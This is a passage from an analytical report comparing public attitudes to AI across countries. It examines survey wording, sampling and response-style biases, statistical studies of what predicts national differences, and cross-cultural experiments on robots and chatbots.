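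Pew found that 52% of respondents were more concerned than excited about AI, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% were in the middle. Gallup and Bentley University asked whether AI does more harm or more good. Gallup (2026) reports that 39% said more harm and 52% said equal amounts of both, and Roser puts the share saying more good at 9%. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 55% expected more harm and 34% more good, leaving 11% for any other answer. The ratio of negative to positive answers was nearly six to one in Pew's survey and about 1.6 to one in Quinnipiac's. Many people evidently choose a middle answer when one is offered but will say AI does more good if they have to pick a side.

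Americans are negative enough about AI that no question wording reversed the result. A more evenly divided public could appear optimistic in one survey and pessimistic in another.

Questions about catastrophe are even more sensitive to wording. When Quinnipiac asked Americans in September 2026 how concerned they were that future AI could threaten human survival, 73% were somewhat or very concerned. A year earlier, no more than 16% of people in any of the nine countries YouGov polled, including the United States, put AI among the three most likely causes of human extinction. Despite the gap in time, the polls differ mainly in what they asked people to do. Quinnipiac named the danger and asked how concerned people were, while YouGov had people choose among several threats, including nuclear war.

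The middle answer also matters for the comparison between the United States and South Korea. Survey researchers have often found that people in East Asia choose middle options more readily than Americans, and most people in South Korea and Japan chose Pew's middle answer. But 53% of Germans did too, so a regional habit cannot be the whole reason.

A rough check is to leave out the middle group and compare only people who took a side. Among them, 83% of Americans were concerned in 2025, compared with 63% of Germans and 42% of South Koreans. The countries still differ, but the South Korean figure covers only the 38% of people there who took a side.

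### Who ends up in the sample

An online survey can be good if its participants are recruited at random. Four of Roser's five surveys used online panels whose organisers had recruited members at random, mostly by writing to randomly chosen addresses. Roser left out polls of opt-in panels, which anyone can join. As a warning, he cites an opt-in poll in which one in five young American adults called the Holocaust a myth. Pew then put the same question to its own randomly recruited panel, and only 3% of that age group agreed.

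Most international comparisons of attitudes to AI use online panels of volunteers. In rich countries, where nearly everyone is online, the main problem is that volunteers may differ from other people. In poorer countries, online panels also miss people without a good connection, and the people they reach are more likely to be urban and well educated. Ipsos, for example, describes its Indian sample as more urban and higher in social class in its technical note.

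The error probably makes people look more enthusiastic about AI than they are. Pew found that concern was generally greater among people with less education. In many countries, people who had heard a lot about AI were more likely to be excited about it. In South Korea, 39% of those who had heard a lot were mainly excited, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little.

Online surveys probably overstate the gap between enthusiastic emerging economies and doubtful rich ones. In Pew's face-to-face interviews, which included people who are seldom online, 30% of South Africans, 31% of Kenyans and 35% of Mexicans were mainly concerned about AI, all close to the 25-country median of 34%.

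### Agreeing by habit

A response style is a habit of answering that has little to do with the subject of the question. The best known is agreeing with whatever the pollster states, which survey researchers have long found more common in some countries than others. It can distort any survey that asks people to agree or disagree.

A pollster can estimate how many people in each country agree with statements out of habit by including two that contradict each other. For example, a survey might include "AI will do more harm than good" and later "AI will do more good than harm". The pollster treats anyone who agrees with both as agreeing out of habit and removes them from the results.

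| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Agree that AI will do more harm | 60% | 55% |
| Agree with both statements | 30% | 10% |
| Agree only that AI will do more harm | 30% | 45% |
| Share of the remaining people who expect more harm | 30 of 70 = 43% | 45 of 90 = 50% |

Country A looks five points more worried than Country B before the correction and seven points less worried after it, because the habit was three times as common in A. Many published rankings of countries depend on gaps no larger than that.

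Applying the same correction to real polls, by removing everyone who reported being both excited and nervous, would also remove people who meant both answers, since the two feelings are not opposites. In the Ipsos survey, the shares of Indians who were excited and who were nervous add up to about 143%, compared with 93% for Canadians. Some of that difference may well come from people agreeing out of habit.

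Many people probably feel both hopeful and worried about AI. Before settling its 2026 questions, Gallup held long interviews with 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom, and tried asking them to choose between "hopeful" and "worried". According to Lau and Nugroho's *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, many people resisted the choice. An Indian woman put herself at 70% hopeful and 30% worried, and a South African man felt pride, unease and fear. Gallup therefore switched to a separate question for each emotion. This lets people express mixed feelings, but it also gives anyone who says yes by habit more chances to do so.

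### People who do not know

When a quarter of a sample has no opinion, as in India, the pollster can defensibly keep those people in the total or leave them out, but the choice can change the results a lot. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) used the World Values Survey, an academic survey that asks people in many countries about their beliefs, including whether AI is good or bad for humanity. It found that recoding "don't know" answers moved the share of respondents counted as able to judge AI by up to 32.4 percentage points, far more than most of the differences pollsters report between neighbouring countries.

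People without an opinion also differ from the rest of the public. In several of Pew's countries, people who were online less often were less likely to answer the question about concern and excitement. Leaving out people who didn't answer therefore skews even a random sample towards frequent internet users, the people who fill online panels.

### Whether the question means the same thing

Measurement invariance is the property that a question measures the same thing in each country. A simple model shows why comparing scores requires it:

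average answer = *a* + *b* × average attitude

Here *a* is the baseline for answers in a country, regardless of people's attitude, and *b* is how strongly their attitude affects their answers. A habit of agreeing with survey statements raises *a*. A translation that uses a stronger word for "worried" lowers it, because fewer people will say the word describes them. If *a* or *b* differs between two countries, their publics can have the same attitude but different scores.

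Statisticians test for invariance by asking several questions about one attitude and checking whether the answers relate to one another in the same way in every country. Most AI polls report a single question on each subject, so pollsters cannot run this test or tell how much of a country's average comes from *a*.

Translation may be one reason surveys of Italy disagree. The usual Italian word for "concerned", *preoccupato*, is closer to "worried", while *nervoso* often means irritable. A questionnaire using those words would record more concern and less nervousness than an English one, even if Italians and Britons felt the same.

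People also differ in what they think AI is. Gallup's participants mostly thought of chatbots, and some South Africans called every AI tool "ChatGPT". An abstract definition confused people in all four countries, so Gallup now lists common uses and names tools familiar in each country. That should make the question easier to understand, but it also means people in different countries have different products in mind. Lau and Nugroho say Gallup will monitor whether the new definition produces comparable answers.

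General mood may affect the answers too. Gallup found more negative than positive feeling about AI only in the United States, Egypt and Palestine. Diego-Rosell, the Gallup scientist who reported the results, told Gault (2026), in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, that people who already live with a lot of stress may also react negatively to AI. He added that Gallup's data cannot separate the effect of that stress from people's views of AI itself.

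### Caution and the Chinese figures

People under an authoritarian government may give a pollster the answer they think is safe. Political scientists can measure this caution with a list experiment. They show half the sample a few harmless statements and the other half the same statements plus a sensitive one, and ask each person only how many they agree with. The difference between the two groups' averages gives the share who agree with the sensitive statement, without anyone revealing whether they do. List experiments in China have found much less support for the country's leaders than direct questions have.

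In China, AI is a less dangerous subject than the Communist Party, but some respondents may see criticism of the technology as criticism of policy, because the government has made leadership in AI a national goal. Pew's 25-country survey did not include China, so the Chinese figures come mainly from online panels and from Gallup.

Caution alone is unlikely to explain the largest contrast. In the Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents said they were excited, against 26% of Canadians. If the Chinese were in fact no more excited than the Canadians, more than two thirds of those who said they were excited would have to be pretending. The figure for nervousness is much less reliable. Ipsos recorded 40% in China, but if a third of the others were hiding their nervousness, the true share would be 60%, close to Britain's.

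Surveys by Gallup and by Gillespie and colleagues also found the Chinese unusually positive about AI. This suggests the finding doesn't depend on one survey's wording, but the same caution among respondents could affect all three surveys. The results support the conclusion that the Chinese are more enthusiastic than Canadians or Britons, but they aren't reliable enough to establish exact percentages or to rank China against India.

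### Which contrasts survive

The best-supported finding is that Americans lean towards worry about AI. All five of Roser's surveys show this. Americans tied for most concerned in Pew's 2025 survey and were the most worried in Gallup's, where 74% of those who had heard of AI felt worried. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* also ranks them among the most pessimistic publics on disinformation and jobs.

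The contrast between the English-speaking countries and continental Europe holds on average, though not for every country. It appears in the Pew and YouGov surveys and in a third poll, of nearly 14,000 people. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* reports that 50% of Americans and 46% of Britons in that poll thought AI's effects on society were already negative, compared with 35% of continental Europeans. But 67% of Dutch people told Gallup they were worried, more than in Canada (64%) or Britain (63%), even though concern in the Netherlands was only average in Pew's survey. France's position also varies between surveys. In YouGov's *AI's rise sparks more caution than optimism across 17 markets*, 27% of French people described themselves as concerned, about the same share as in the US and Britain, and another 30% as cautious.

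In most surveys, people in emerging economies are more hopeful about AI than people in rich ones. That contrast is probably real, though online samples exaggerate it. The two groups differ more in the benefits they expect than in how much they fear AI, as the nearly equal nervousness of Indians and Britons suggests. The evidence for ranking individual countries is weaker. Italy, Brazil and Indonesia each look worried in one survey and hopeful in another, so a theory that depends on their exact positions has little support.

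South Korea is an intermediate case. Its low concern in 2025 is not the result of missing answers, and it remains when the middle group is excluded. But the finding comes from Pew's question alone, and by 2026 South Koreans no longer leaned towards excitement on that question either. The evidence that Americans are worried is stronger than the evidence that South Koreans are relatively unconcerned, because Americans express worry however pollsters ask.

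## Statistical studies of what explains country differences

Researchers have tried to explain why attitudes to AI differ between countries by looking for traits that correlate with those attitudes, either in individuals (education, trust, values) or in whole countries (income, form of government). They have had more success identifying which people within a country like AI than explaining why some countries like it more than others.

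### How the studies work

A typical study uses answers about AI from thousands of people in a few dozen countries. Researchers measure how far apart the country averages are, then add individual predictors and see how much of the gap remains. If South Koreans were calmer than Americans only because more of them thought well of science, there would be no gap between South Koreans and Americans who hold the same view of science. Any gap that remains comes from something else about the countries, or from how people there answer surveys, and researchers can try to explain it with country predictors such as income per person. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a nine-country study of support for military AI, uses this method to separate differences that come from the mix of people in each country from those that do not.

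Country predictors can explain at most the share of variance that lies between countries:

share between countries = *B* / (*B* + *W*)

Here *B* is the variance of the country averages, and *W* is the average variance within countries. Suppose 60% of people in one country think AI is good, and 50% in another country of the same size. *B* is then 0.0025 and *W* is 0.245, so only 1% of the variance lies between the countries. Even a 34-point gap, like the one between Americans and South Koreans in 2025, gives only 13%. A difference between countries can therefore matter a great deal in politics, where majorities count, even when it accounts for a small share of the variance.

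Patterns across country averages may not hold for individuals, and assuming that they do is called the ecological fallacy. The table shows an invented example with 100 people in each country.

| | Better-off people | Worse-off people | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A (rich) | 80 people, 50% worried | 20 people, 70% worried | 54% worried |
| Country B (poor) | 20 people, 20% worried | 80 people, 40% worried | 36% worried |

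In both countries, better-off people are 20 points less worried than worse-off people, so personal wealth doesn't explain why Country A, the richer country, is more worried on average. Its higher average comes from something that affects rich and poor alike.

Gillespie and colleagues found a similar pattern in real data. People in advanced economies trusted AI less than people in emerging ones, yet people with higher incomes reported more trust than people with lower incomes. It would therefore be wrong to infer from the country averages that wealthier people trust AI less.

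### Who thinks well of AI

Rice and Wu (2025), in *Difference in and Influences on Public Opinion About Artificial Intelligence*, analysed a telephone survey that Pew Research Center ran in 20 economies between December 2019 and March 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT. Of the 32,330 adults surveyed, 27,721 said whether AI had been good or bad for society, and 65% of those said good. Differences between economies accounted for about 6.6% of the variance in answers, and still accounted for 5% after controlling for sex, age, education, religiousness, trust in institutions and views of science.

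Views of science were the strongest individual predictor. Each step up a three-point scale of how positively people saw science's effect on society multiplied the odds of calling AI good by 1.72. Each point on a four-point scale of trust in institutions multiplied them by 1.66, and being male by 1.53. Age made almost no difference. All the predictors together, including the economy, explained only 14% to 19% of the variance in people's views of AI.

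South Koreans were already more favourable than Americans before ChatGPT, by 78% to 56%, so differences in how the two publics responded to chatbots cannot have created the gap. The study cannot show what did, because Rice and Wu included no country predictors. Their adjusted figures for individual economies are also hard to interpret. Americans are 13 points more favourable than the French before adjustment, but less favourable after it.

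Other studies also find that individual characteristics leave much of the difference between countries unexplained. Wang's 2025 study of public perceptions of AI in 20 countries, cited by Flanders and Nungsari, found that both individual and country-level factors matter. In *Who lets AI take over?*, Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues (2026) analysed a 2023 online survey of 30,994 people in 35 countries. Respondents said whether they would use an AI companion, talk to a chatbot about a minor mental health problem, let an AI teach their child, or accept a diagnosis from an AI doctor. Trust in online information was the best predictor for all four roles. But national differences of nearly 30 percentage points remained after adjusting for that trust, optimism, life satisfaction, anxiety, loneliness and gender.

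Yankouskaya and colleagues attribute those 30 points to the independent influence of country context, but some of them may come from response style. Respondents agreed or disagreed with four statements that all favoured AI, so a national habit of agreeing with survey statements would produce the same answers as a national willingness to rely on AI.

### The World Values Survey study

Flanders and Nungsari made the widest search for predictors, using provisional data from the eighth wave of the World Values Survey. The data cover 40,960 people surveyed in 2024 and 2025 in 24 countries, including the United States, Canada, Japan, Sweden, Nigeria and Indonesia, but not South Korea, China or India. Of the 33,803 people who said whether AI was good or bad for humanity, 57% said good.

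The researchers trained a machine-learning model to predict these answers from 287 other survey items, excluding nationality. When they compared a randomly chosen person who thought AI good with a randomly chosen person who thought it bad, the model ranked the first person higher 76.9% of the time. Guessing would get this right 50% of the time.

Optimism about science contributed most to the pooled model's predictions, by a wide margin. People who said that science and technology make the world better were more likely to think AI good. When Flanders and Nungsari removed that question, the score fell to 0.747. They also trained a separate model for each country ten times, using different subsets of people. The science question was among the ten most useful items in at least one run in all 24 countries, and in at least half the runs in 20 of them. Gender, the next most consistent item, was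 in the top ten in at least half the runs in only five countries. Openness to letting experts make decisions, a university education, use of email and favourable views of immigration also helped the pooled model, but the top-ten lists for individual countries were unstable.

People who like technology also tend to like AI. Rice and Wu found the same link in data from before ChatGPT, so it held both before and after ChatGPT's release. If people form a general view of science early and keep it, their view of AI may be more stable than the newness of the subject suggests.

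However, the link does not hold everywhere. Flanders and Nungsari repeatedly trained a model on 23 of 24 countries and used it to predict opinion in the remaining one. The average score was 0.654, but in Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco it was below 0.55, barely better than guessing. People in these four countries like or dislike AI for different reasons than people in most of the others.

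### Values and groups of countries

Flanders and Nungsari also tested whether people's values divide them into supporters and opponents of AI. They sorted all 40,960 people into 11 profiles based on their answers to 243 questions, none about AI or nationality, and only then looked at what the people in each profile thought of AI.

Opinions of AI differed little between the profiles. The most favourable profile, in which 62% thought AI good, consisted of secular people who were liberal about private life and had little confidence in institutions. The least favourable, at 49%, consisted of religious people with traditional views of the family. But another religious profile, whose members broadly accepted their country's institutions, was at 61%, and the most secular and cosmopolitan profile was at only 54%. The profiles explained just 0.7% of the variance in opinion. When the researchers rebuilt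 them with an equal number of people from each country, many people changed profile, but the profiles still explained about 1% or less of the variance.

A country made up entirely of people with the most favourable profile would differ by only 13 points from one made up entirely of people with the least favourable. Real countries are mixtures, so the profiles would produce smaller differences between them. Yet the gap between South Koreans and Americans was 22 points in Rice and Wu's data. This counts against explaining national differences by national values, at least when those values are treated as a general package.

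The results also give little general support to Prediction 2, that egalitarian and communitarian people worry more. Among the secular cosmopolitans, many of whom live in Canada and Sweden, people who favoured redistribution had a lower opinion of AI, as the theory predicts. The link was inconsistent across the other profiles. The theory may describe Western liberal publics better than others.

Flanders and Nungsari then grouped the countries by their mix of profiles and their average values, again without using opinions of AI. The first two columns of figures below are theirs. The last column is the product of those two, which roughly estimates the share of people who think AI is good, counting those who have never heard of it in the total.

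| Group | Countries | Think AI good, of those with an opinion | Had an opinion rather than never having heard of AI | Think AI good, counting both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious-traditional | Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia, Morocco | 65.7% | 82.5% | 54% |
| Mixed | Bolivia, Colombia, Guatemala, Ivory Coast, Kenya, Malaysia, Nigeria, Pakistan, Peru, South Africa | 57.3% | 87.0% | 50% |
| Secular | Andorra, Canada, Greece, Japan, Singapore, Slovakia, Sweden, Taiwan, Thailand, United States | 61.0% | 94.2% | 57% |

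The four religious-traditional countries were the most favourable to AI but the least optimistic about science, even though optimism about science was the strongest predictor of a favourable view among individuals. Within those countries, science optimists were not detectably more favourable to AI than other people. In the secular group, a person one standard deviation more optimistic about science than their compatriots was about 14 percentage points more likely to think AI is good.

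The religious-traditional group's lead depends on leaving out people who had not heard of AI. Including them puts the secular group slightly ahead. People in Egypt or Indonesia who have heard of AI are probably not typical of their country's population, and Morocco's data show nobody as unaware of AI, which may reflect how interviewers there handled the question. The safest conclusion is that the three groups differ by a few points and that their order is uncertain.

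### Income and growth

An Economics Observatory article, published on a British site where economists write about policy questions, uses an Ipsos poll to show that people in richer countries are generally less optimistic about AI, as Prediction 4 implies. In every country with income per person below $36,000, adjusted for local prices, people expected AI to bring more benefits than drawbacks. Richer countries such as the United States, Switzerland and Norway were the most cautious, though Singapore, also rich, was optimistic. The article also describes a study of 14,000 workers in 31 countries, in which workers in more developed countries expected AI to have less economic impact.

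That study suggests several reasons, none of them easy to test. People in poorer countries may see AI as a way to modernise industry and make up for skill shortages. Workers in richer countries may know more about information technology and its dangers. They are also more likely to do the service jobs that generative AI can automate, whereas earlier automation mostly affected factories. These reasons concern economic interest, whereas Inglehart and Beck argued that security frees people to worry about things other than income.

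Surveys that rely less on online panels show a much weaker link between income and pessimism about AI. In Rice and Wu's telephone data, India was the most favourable, but the next four were Singapore, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, all rich economies. Malaysia and Brazil, at 54% and 55%, were slightly below the United States. In the World Values Survey, the secular countries, most of them rich, were somewhat more favourable than the mixed group, nearly all of them poorer. Part of the link probably comes from the bias of online panels, and part may have appeared since 2020, as people in rich countries saw what generative AI could do to office work.

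Growth might matter more than income, since people who have seen technology raise living standards quickly have reason to expect more of it. Singapore, Taiwan and South Korea fit this idea, but Japan does not. Its economy has grown slowly for decades, yet 78% of Japanese people with an opinion thought AI was good in 2020. None of these analyses includes growth as a predictor.

### Hopes for the national economy

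Carmichael (2025) reported for Ipsos in *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* that the publics most excited about AI, such as Thais, Indonesians and Malaysians, tended to be those most likely to think it would benefit their economies. In 2026, Ipsos found that Americans were the most likely of 32 publics to expect AI to make their country's economy worse.

The correlation is probably real, but it explains little. People who like AI will tend to expect good things from it, including for the economy, so their excitement could just as easily cause their economic hopes as result from them. A better test would ask people how they expect the economy to do before mentioning AI, then check whether their answers predict their views of AI.

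Ipsos has also suggested that publics who want to change their position welcome AI, while those protecting their position do not. This could plausibly explain why Indonesians are keener on AI than Canadians, but it fits individuals poorly. People with more to protect are often more favourable. Gillespie and colleagues found this for high earners, and people with more education and resources thought better of AI in the secular group of countries in the World Values Survey.

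But rejecting Ipsos's claim on that ground would be the ecological fallacy in reverse, because the claim is about national publics. Indonesians of every class may feel that their country is rising, while Canadians of every class may feel that theirs has something to lose. Still, almost any country enthusiastic about AI can be described as wanting to change its position, including rich ones such as Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. To test the claim, pollsters would have to measure the desire for change separately from opinions of AI.

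### Trust in government and democracy

Prediction 3 was that people who trust those in charge of AI see less risk in it. Averages for some countries support this. According to Stanford HAI, Southeast Asian publics are consistently both the most optimistic about AI and the most trusting of their governments to regulate it. Ipsos describes the United States as an outlier for combining low trust with high nervousness, but treats trust as only one part of the explanation.

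The evidence about individuals is mixed. In Rice and Wu's data, people who trusted institutions were significantly more favourable to AI in 17 of the 20 economies. The exceptions were India, Taiwan and South Korea, which were among the four economies most favourable to AI. Trusting and distrustful people there had fairly similar opinions of AI, so trust is unlikely to explain why South Koreans thought well of it. Trust in business leaders mattered more than trust in any other institution in the survey, and trust in the military did not matter.

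Flanders and Nungsari found that the effect of trust on attitudes to AI depended on whom people trusted. After controlling for the other factors in their model, they found that people with more confidence in their government than their compatriots had could be less favourable to AI. They suggest that some people may welcome AI because they trust their institutions to manage it well, while others may welcome it because they think officials are corrupt or biased and hope a machine would be fairer. The World Values Survey did not ask whether people wanted AI to replace anyone, so the researchers could not tell which was happening.

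A country's form of government may matter too. *Democracy and AI Acceptance* (Kiss and Rosa-García, 2025) compares the national averages that Gillespie and colleagues collected in 47 countries with the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index, which scores countries from 0 to 10. People in more democratic countries trusted and accepted AI less. The paper also examines how much of the greater enthusiasm in emerging economies is accounted for by their level of democracy. The table gives the lead of emerging economies in points on the survey's scales.

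| | Lead of emerging economies | After allowing for democracy | After also allowing for age, sex, education, income and AI literacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| Seeing AI as trustworthy | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| Acceptance of AI | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.07 |

Controlling for democracy removes more than a third of the lead. Adding all the other predictors leaves only a small lead, which is no longer statistically significant for trust and acceptance. Democracy still predicts lower acceptance and lower perceived trustworthiness in this full model, but its link with trust is no longer statistically significant.

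Kiss and Rosa-García found that the link persisted when they dropped China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt, when they used two other democracy indices, and when they replaced the 2024 scores with scores from 2017, before AI could have affected them. They propose that people used to opaque decisions by the authorities object less to opaque decisions by machines, or that people brought up to defer to authority extend that deference to AI. Country averages cannot confirm either explanation.

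Another possible explanation is that people in less democratic countries, such as China, are cautious about what they tell pollsters, which would lower recorded distrust without changing anyone's opinion. This would also explain why the link holds for every democracy index, and why scores from 2017 predict distrust as well as recent ones do, since countries' scores tend to change slowly.

### Exposure to AI at work

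Exposure to AI can mean using it or being at risk of losing work to it, and the two might have opposite effects on opinion. Gillespie and colleagues found that 72% of employees in emerging economies regularly used AI at work, compared with 49% in advanced ones. On average, then, more use goes with more trust, as Prediction 1 implies. The workers' study that the Economics Observatory describes suggests that a higher risk of replacement goes with less trust. That risk may be greater in rich countries because more people there do office work.

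Kiss and Rosa-García's figures appear to support the idea that using AI makes people trust it more. They combined people's knowledge of AI, their confidence in using it and whether they had had training into a set of literacy measures. Democracy alone explained 47% of the variation in trust between countries, and democracy plus literacy explained 83%. But people rated their own knowledge and confidence in the same questionnaire in which they rated AI. In countries where people tend to give generous ratings, both sets of scores will be high, which can produce a strong link between literacy and trust even if using AI has no effect on trust. It is also uncertain which causes which, since people who already trust AI are more likely to use it and sign up for training.

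Among rich countries, those that use AI more are often not more optimistic about it. The Economics Observatory cites a survey in which 55% of American adults used AI tools and a Microsoft estimate of under 30% for Denmark, though the two figures may not be comparable. Danes were among the more positive publics in YouGov's nine-country poll, while Americans are among the most worried anywhere. That worry persists even though 49% of American workers say AI has saved them time at work, according to Ipsos.

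### What 20 to 50 countries can show

With so few countries, estimates are imprecise. If a researcher finds a correlation of 0.5 between income and worry in 24 countries, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.12 to 0.75. With 47 countries, it runs from 0.25 to 0.69. Even these ranges are too narrow, because they assume that the countries are a random sample and independent of one another. Pollsters choose countries that they can reach and that their clients care about, and neighbouring countries share news, history and often language.

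Kiss and Rosa-García's fullest model has 11 predictors, or about four countries for each. They warn that having only 47 countries limits how many controls they can include without overfitting, which means fitting accidents of the sample. When they tried to add a measure of individualism, they lost five countries that had no score. The predictors also overlap, because rich countries tend to be democratic, older and better educated. A model can separate the effects of two such predictors only by relying on the few countries where they diverge, such as Singapore or the Gulf states, so adding or dropping one of those countries can change the result.

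These studies are more useful for ruling out explanations than for establishing them. Low income cannot be necessary for enthusiasm about AI, since Singapore is rich and enthusiastic. Differences in population makeup, as far as surveys have measured them, do not explain the gaps between countries. Optimism about science predicts well who likes AI within most countries, but it did not predict which group of countries liked AI most.

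Differences in democracy and AI literacy both help to explain why people in emerging economies trust AI more, but they have very different implications for how long the gap will last. If the form of government is responsible, the gap could persist for decades. If training and regular use are responsible, it could narrow within a few years as employers in rich countries catch up. The averages from 47 countries are consistent with either explanation, and a single round of surveys cannot show what will happen if a country changes.

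## Experiments on culture, information and use

An experiment can show the effect of one particular change because the researcher decides at random who gets it. If a random half of the participants read a warning about AI and the other half read nothing, a difference between the groups that is too large to be chance must come from the warning. Researchers cannot randomly assign the country people grow up in, so cross-cultural experiments vary something smaller, such as how human a robot looks, and compare its effect in different countries.

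Comparing effects rather than averages also reduces the problem of response styles. In the earlier model of measurement invariance, subtracting one group's average from another's within the same country removes the baseline *a*:

difference between groups = *b* × difference in attitude

A national tendency to agree with everything then does little harm, but a tendency to avoid the ends of the scale lowers *b* and makes every effect in that country look smaller.

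Few researchers have combined experiments with comparisons between countries. Of the 251 studies that Biały and colleagues reviewed, 12.4% used survey experiments and 10.4% covered several countries, so at most 26 did both.

### Humanlike robots in Japan and the United States

A popular explanation of East Asian attitudes to machines is based on religion. Shinto and Buddhism have roots in animism, the belief that objects can have spirits, so a robot with a personality should not seem strange. Judaism and Christianity set humans apart from everything else, so a machine that resembles a person should seem threatening.

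Castelo and Sarvary (2022), in *Cross-Cultural Differences in Comfort with Humanlike Robots*, tested one consequence of this idea, that making robots more humanlike should reduce Americans' comfort more than Japanese people's. In the first of three online experiments, 250 Americans and 143 Japanese people each saw a picture of one home robot and rated how creeped out, uneasy and unnerved they would feel with it. The researchers turned these ratings into a comfort score from 0 to 10. For Jibo, which hardly looks human, Americans averaged 7.24 and Japanese participants 6.15. For Nadine, an android that closely resembles a woman, the averages were 4.87 and 5.47. Japanese participants were less comfortable than Americans with Jibo and more comfortable with Nadine, but the difference for Nadine could be due to chance.

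The second experiment, with 200 Americans and 193 Japanese participants, added two pictures of the woman Nadine is modelled on. One had a truthful label and the other presented her as a robot.

| Picture shown | Americans' comfort | Japanese participants' comfort |
|---|---|---|
| The woman, labelled as human | 8.35 | 7.42 |
| Kuri, a robot that looks slightly human | 6.77 | 6.97 |
| The same woman, labelled as a robot | 4.61 | 5.68 |
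| Nadine, the android | 3.34 | 5.19 |

Labeling the same photograph "robot" lowered scores by 3.7 points among Americans and 1.7 points among Japanese participants. Both groups ranked the four pictures in the same order, but the Japanese scores were closer together. That could happen if Japanese participants tended to avoid the ends of the scale, so this experiment is weak evidence of a difference in attitude.

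In the third experiment, Castelo and Sarvary showed 201 Americans and 202 Japanese people a picture of Pepper, a customer service robot. They told a random half in each country that Pepper could understand and express emotions, and the other half that it could not. The emotional description lowered Americans' comfort from 6.78 to 5.86 and raised Japanese participants' comfort from 5.02 to 5.64. This result is harder to explain by cautious use of the rating scale, which can shrink an effect but cannot reverse it. However, the Japanese increase was borderline statistically significant, and even with the emotional Pepper, Japanese participants were no more comfortable than Americans.

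### What Chinese and American respondents want from AI

*How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compared 127 European Americans, 105 African Americans and 116 Chinese people in an online study. Each participant read about a future AI, such as one that manages a home or helps people learn, and then described their ideal version of it.

On a five-point scale, Chinese respondents rated the importance of human control over the AI at 3.72, compared with 4.21 among European Americans. They rated a sense of connection with the AI at 3.81, compared with 2.61 among European Americans. African Americans were in between on both. The two gaps run in opposite directions, so a habit of giving high ratings could not have produced both. When choosing between two descriptions, 76% of Chinese respondents and 28% of European Americans preferred an AI with autonomy to one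 with little autonomy. An AI with feelings was the choice of 82% of Chinese respondents and 24% of European Americans.

People who think autonomy is a good quality in a machine may find stories of autonomous AI less alarming, which could help explain why Chinese respondents are more enthusiastic about AI in surveys. But group membership explained only 5% of the variance in how much people valued control, and the Chinese average for control was still well above the middle of the scale. Views about an ideal home manager also may not carry over to a system that its makers cannot switch off.

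Ge and colleagues assigned the AI descriptions at random but could not assign culture, so the gaps may come from other differences between the samples. The Chinese participants were about nine years younger than the European Americans on average, and 70% of them were men. The gaps remained after the researchers adjusted for age, gender, income and familiarity with AI. They could not adjust for differences they had not measured, such as fear of losing a job to a machine.

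Attitudes to social chatbots, which people use for company, also differ between China and the United States, but the results for Japan are less clear. Psychologists showed 360 American, 314 Chinese and 310 Japanese adults a friendly text conversation that had left one person feeling emotionally connected to the other party, which was randomly described as a chatbot or a human. Americans approved of the exchange 0.60 standard deviations less when it involved a chatbot. Chinese participants' approval fell by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The Japanese reaction did not differ significantly from the American one, and Japanese participants found the conversation more unnerving than Americans did under either description.

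In *How Human-like Behavior of Service Robot Affects Social Distance*, Chinese participants rated the same service robot as warmer and more human than Americans did, but no more competent. Chinese people's positive views of machines may therefore come partly from how they see machines' personality rather than their ability.

### Animism and its rivals

Some of these results fit the religious explanation. Castelo and Sarvary asked whether robots have a soul, on a scale from 0 to 10, and the average answer was 2.93 in Japan and 0.71 in the United States. Participants who saw robots as more lifelike were more comfortable with an emotional robot, though the correlation was only 0.19. In the chatbot comparison, Americans differed from both East Asian groups in how much they expected to enjoy talking to a chatbot, and people's tendency to see technology as human accounted for part of that gap.

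However, thinking that robots resemble people is not a religious belief, and it could come from other sources, such as fiction. Japan's best-known fictional robot, Astro Boy, is a hero with feelings, while Hollywood's robots tend to be killers. A Japanese adult who grew up with Astro Boy and has never thought about Shinto might give the same answers as one who visits a shrine every week.

Evidence from Canada counts against inherited animism as an explanation. Among 675 students there, those of East Asian descent disliked the idea of a warm conversation with a chatbot less than those of European descent did, relative to talking with a friend. But the two groups did not differ significantly in animist beliefs. Among students of East Asian descent, those born in Canada expected to enjoy the chatbot a quarter of a standard deviation less than those born elsewhere, which suggests that people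 pick up at least some of the attitude from the society around them. The study cannot show whether they get it from films, friends or schools. In the later comparison of adults, Chinese and Japanese participants scored higher on animism than Americans, so animism may still be the explanation for people raised in East Asia.

Differences in exposure, an alternative to the cultural explanation, explain the Japanese results poorly. Japanese participants in the second robot experiment saw robots in the news media less often than the Americans did and had not encountered significantly more of them. Chinese adults in the chatbot comparison did report more contact with advanced technology than Americans, but controlling for this did not remove the part of the gap that came from seeing technology as human. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), which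 covered users in several countries, heavy AI users were no more likely than others to see a chatbot as human.

These measures record how often people see robots, not what the robots are doing. It is therefore still unclear whether friendly stories about robots make the public friendlier towards them. It is also unclear whether government policy has this effect. *Speech-touch integration for affective human–robot interaction* notes that Japan's government supports care robots because the population is ageing and workers are scarce, and that it remains unclear how culture shapes acceptance of social robots. Where a government presents machines as a remedy for a labour shortage, people have less reason to see them as competitors. Researchers can't randomly assign people to governments, but they could tell half the participants in an experiment about such a policy and see whether their comfort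 with robots rises.

A more basic problem with the religious explanation is that East Asians are not consistently at ease with machines. *Designing for culturally responsive social robots* describes a survey of six nationalities in which Japanese respondents were significantly more concerned about robots' effect on society, and another in which Korean students had more negative attitudes to robots' social influence. In *A comparative psychological evaluation of a robotic avatar in Dubai and Japan*, participants in Japan gave a robotic avatar a discomfort score of 4.67, compared with 4.10 in Dubai, where the main religion, Islam, has no tradition of spirits in machines. Only the participants in Japan found the avatar more discomforting than a human.

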